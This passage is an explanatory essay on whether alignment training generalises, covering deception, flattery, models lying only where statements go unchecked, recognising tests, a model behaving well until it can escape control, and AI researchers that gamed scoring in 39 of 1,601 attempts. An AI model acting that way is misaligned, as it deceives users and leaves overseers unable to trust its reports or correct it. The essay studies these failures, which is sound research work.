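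A model can learn specific ways to cheat without becoming more likely to cheat elsewhere, and honesty training may be just as narrow. For example, a model that learns to admit failed tests might learn only how to write good test reports. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of early alignment training often did not last through later training or carry over to more realistic tests. The experiments show that conduct learned in one setting can spread to others, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

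### Why poor skill shows and feigned good conduct may not

A model can correct mistakes in its skills in a way that doesn't work for its conduct. Suppose it has learned a wrong rule for compound interest. When it plans someone's savings, its totals won't balance, and a capable model will look for the mistake and fix it, because false beliefs about money get in the way of nearly any goal it might have.

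Suppose the model has learned to flatter, which pleases the user and doesn't make any calculation fail. The model may notice the habit, but whether it tries to change will depend on the values it already has, which may include pleasing people. Becoming more capable doesn't give it a reason to adopt its developer's values instead.

More training on the same checks won't expose the problem either. If a developer can check nine tenths of a model's statements, a model that is always honest gets the same score as one that lies only in the remaining tenth, because the developer never scores the lies. When the checks measure skill instead of honesty, a model usually has no reason to do well on the checked tasks and deliberately do badly on the others.

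One reply is that a model can exploit this gap only if it can tell which statements the developer will check. The developer could mix in questions that look uncheckable but have known answers, such as questions about companies whose fraud came to light years later. A model that can't tell these questions from the rest does best by being honest on all of them. This reply weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

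Another reply is that bad conduct often gets noticed. Byrnes's point that people notice most bad work from its results applies to dishonest advisers as well as incompetent ones, if clients share their experiences. Developers can then train against the bad conduct they find. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as it later discovered. But it also reports that more alignment training reduced one part of the problem, biased reasoning, on a test the model had not trained on.

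Failure doesn't always correct poor skill either. The engineer's adviser would not learn from the startup's collapse if the engineer never reported it. In ordinary life, failures of skill and of conduct both eventually come to light, so the difference between them is one of degree. It matters most where the first serious failure would do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

### Alignment research as the hard case

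Many researchers hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research on aligning their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, all at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that neither transfer nor approval is yet good enough for this. They assume that the AI researchers are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Even then, they think the research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe. Their argument runs as follows:

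1. The research has to produce an accurate estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming.
2. Making that estimate requires judgments that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong.
3. AI systems trained on people's judgments will repeat these errors, and reviewers will miss them.
4. In most fields, later results expose such errors. Here, the error could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds it.
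5. The AI researchers must therefore get these judgments right the first time, and approval can't train them to, because people approve of the errors they miss.

A typical judgment of this kind is how well an honesty test on today's models predicts the honesty of a far more capable one. The test has a clear result, but its implications are open to dispute. Capabilities research depends less on such judgments, since a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

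Human researchers also make errors that their colleagues share. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find.

Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose 20 out of 100 research reports contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 15 of them. If training eliminates those 15, only five flawed reports remain. That is an improvement, but reviewers miss all five, so the developer would see a perfect review record despite the remaining errors.

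AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. AI systems will produce so much research that reviewers will be short of time, and some of it may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all, so reviewers could approve it only on trust.

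The results are also hard to combine, because research by copies of one model is likely to share assumptions. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being a schemer, and it passes ten tests. An honest model always passes, while a scheming one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

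But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests rely on the same false theory of how models behave, so that any model would pass them. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9 per cent, some 90 times higher. A developer who treated the test results as independent would be far too confident, even though every report could be accurate about its own test.

Bowkis and colleagues also reject the hope that enough practice on checkable tasks will solve the problem. They attribute models' good writing to training on writing itself, which they say people can judge reliably. That view of people's judgment is too simple for literary prose, where experts and general readers preferred different texts. Still, their explanation is a fair reason not to treat good writing as proof that training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

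A more careful plan is to train on a checkable task closely related to the real one. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a test that would expose a dishonest model. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the wrong thing. And developers who can't judge the new test can't check directly whether the training worked.

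The researchers offer an argument but do not measure how often such errors would slip through. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are easy to catch. They also suggest experiments that could reduce the uncertainty, such as giving AI systems records of research projects that ended after the systems' training data was collected, then comparing the systems' judgments with what the projects eventually found.

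### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK institute's alignment team, describes the missing feedback as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but gives little evidence about its effects in patients. Giving it to patients is much more informative, but some may die if it fails.

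The note illustrates the trade-off with three ways to train an AI system to make money:

- It could try to increase the value of a virtual trading account. Nobody loses anything if it fails, but success may not carry over to real markets.
- It could trade with real money, which gives more direct feedback and can cause real losses.
- It could try to raise a company's valuation by any legal means. This is closest to what an owner wants, and carries the greatest financial and legal risk.

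A developer can move gradually from one to the next. Even with the last, an irresponsible company could fail several times and learn something from each failure. This feedback also helps with work that is hard to judge by itself, such as a document on company culture, because its effects should eventually show up in profits.

The most direct test of alignment would be to release a system more capable than people and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Unlike a delayed outcome, the result might arrive quickly, but nobody could use it to correct the system afterwards. The safe alternatives are indirect, and according to the note, one of them, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, might be unwise.

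The note claims only that the feedback itself does little harm when a system is trained to make money. It does not claim that such training is safe, since the resulting system might still be misaligned. If this difference in feedback lasts, capabilities could improve faster than alignment even if alignment is solvable.

One reader of the note replied that AI has so far progressed in small steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn from failures while they are still survivable, and most of what they learn should apply to the next model. The note treats this as one of the main points in dispute. The hardest case for the reply would be a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to escape control, because its earlier behaviour would give developers no warning.

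### Ten failures that could be measured

Where failures can be measured, automated research has already done well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misconduct to reduce in other models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each one, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

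(new score − old score) ÷ (best possible score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 45 per cent. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

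The AI researchers found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the researchers had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in longer conversations where another model tried to provoke misconduct. About 74 per cent of the methods trained a model partly on its own answers, which fits the idea that training can bring out good conduct a model has already learned about. Improving scores on a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so variety seems to matter for conduct as it does for skill.

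Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the AI researchers because the 28 people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. This is encouraging for the plan of having each model help align the next, although the score covers only the same ten failures.

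The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring system found these cases, and none affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that the AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined cheat could tamper with the scoring.

They limit their conclusion to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on other failures. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An automated researcher also has no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought to measure yet.
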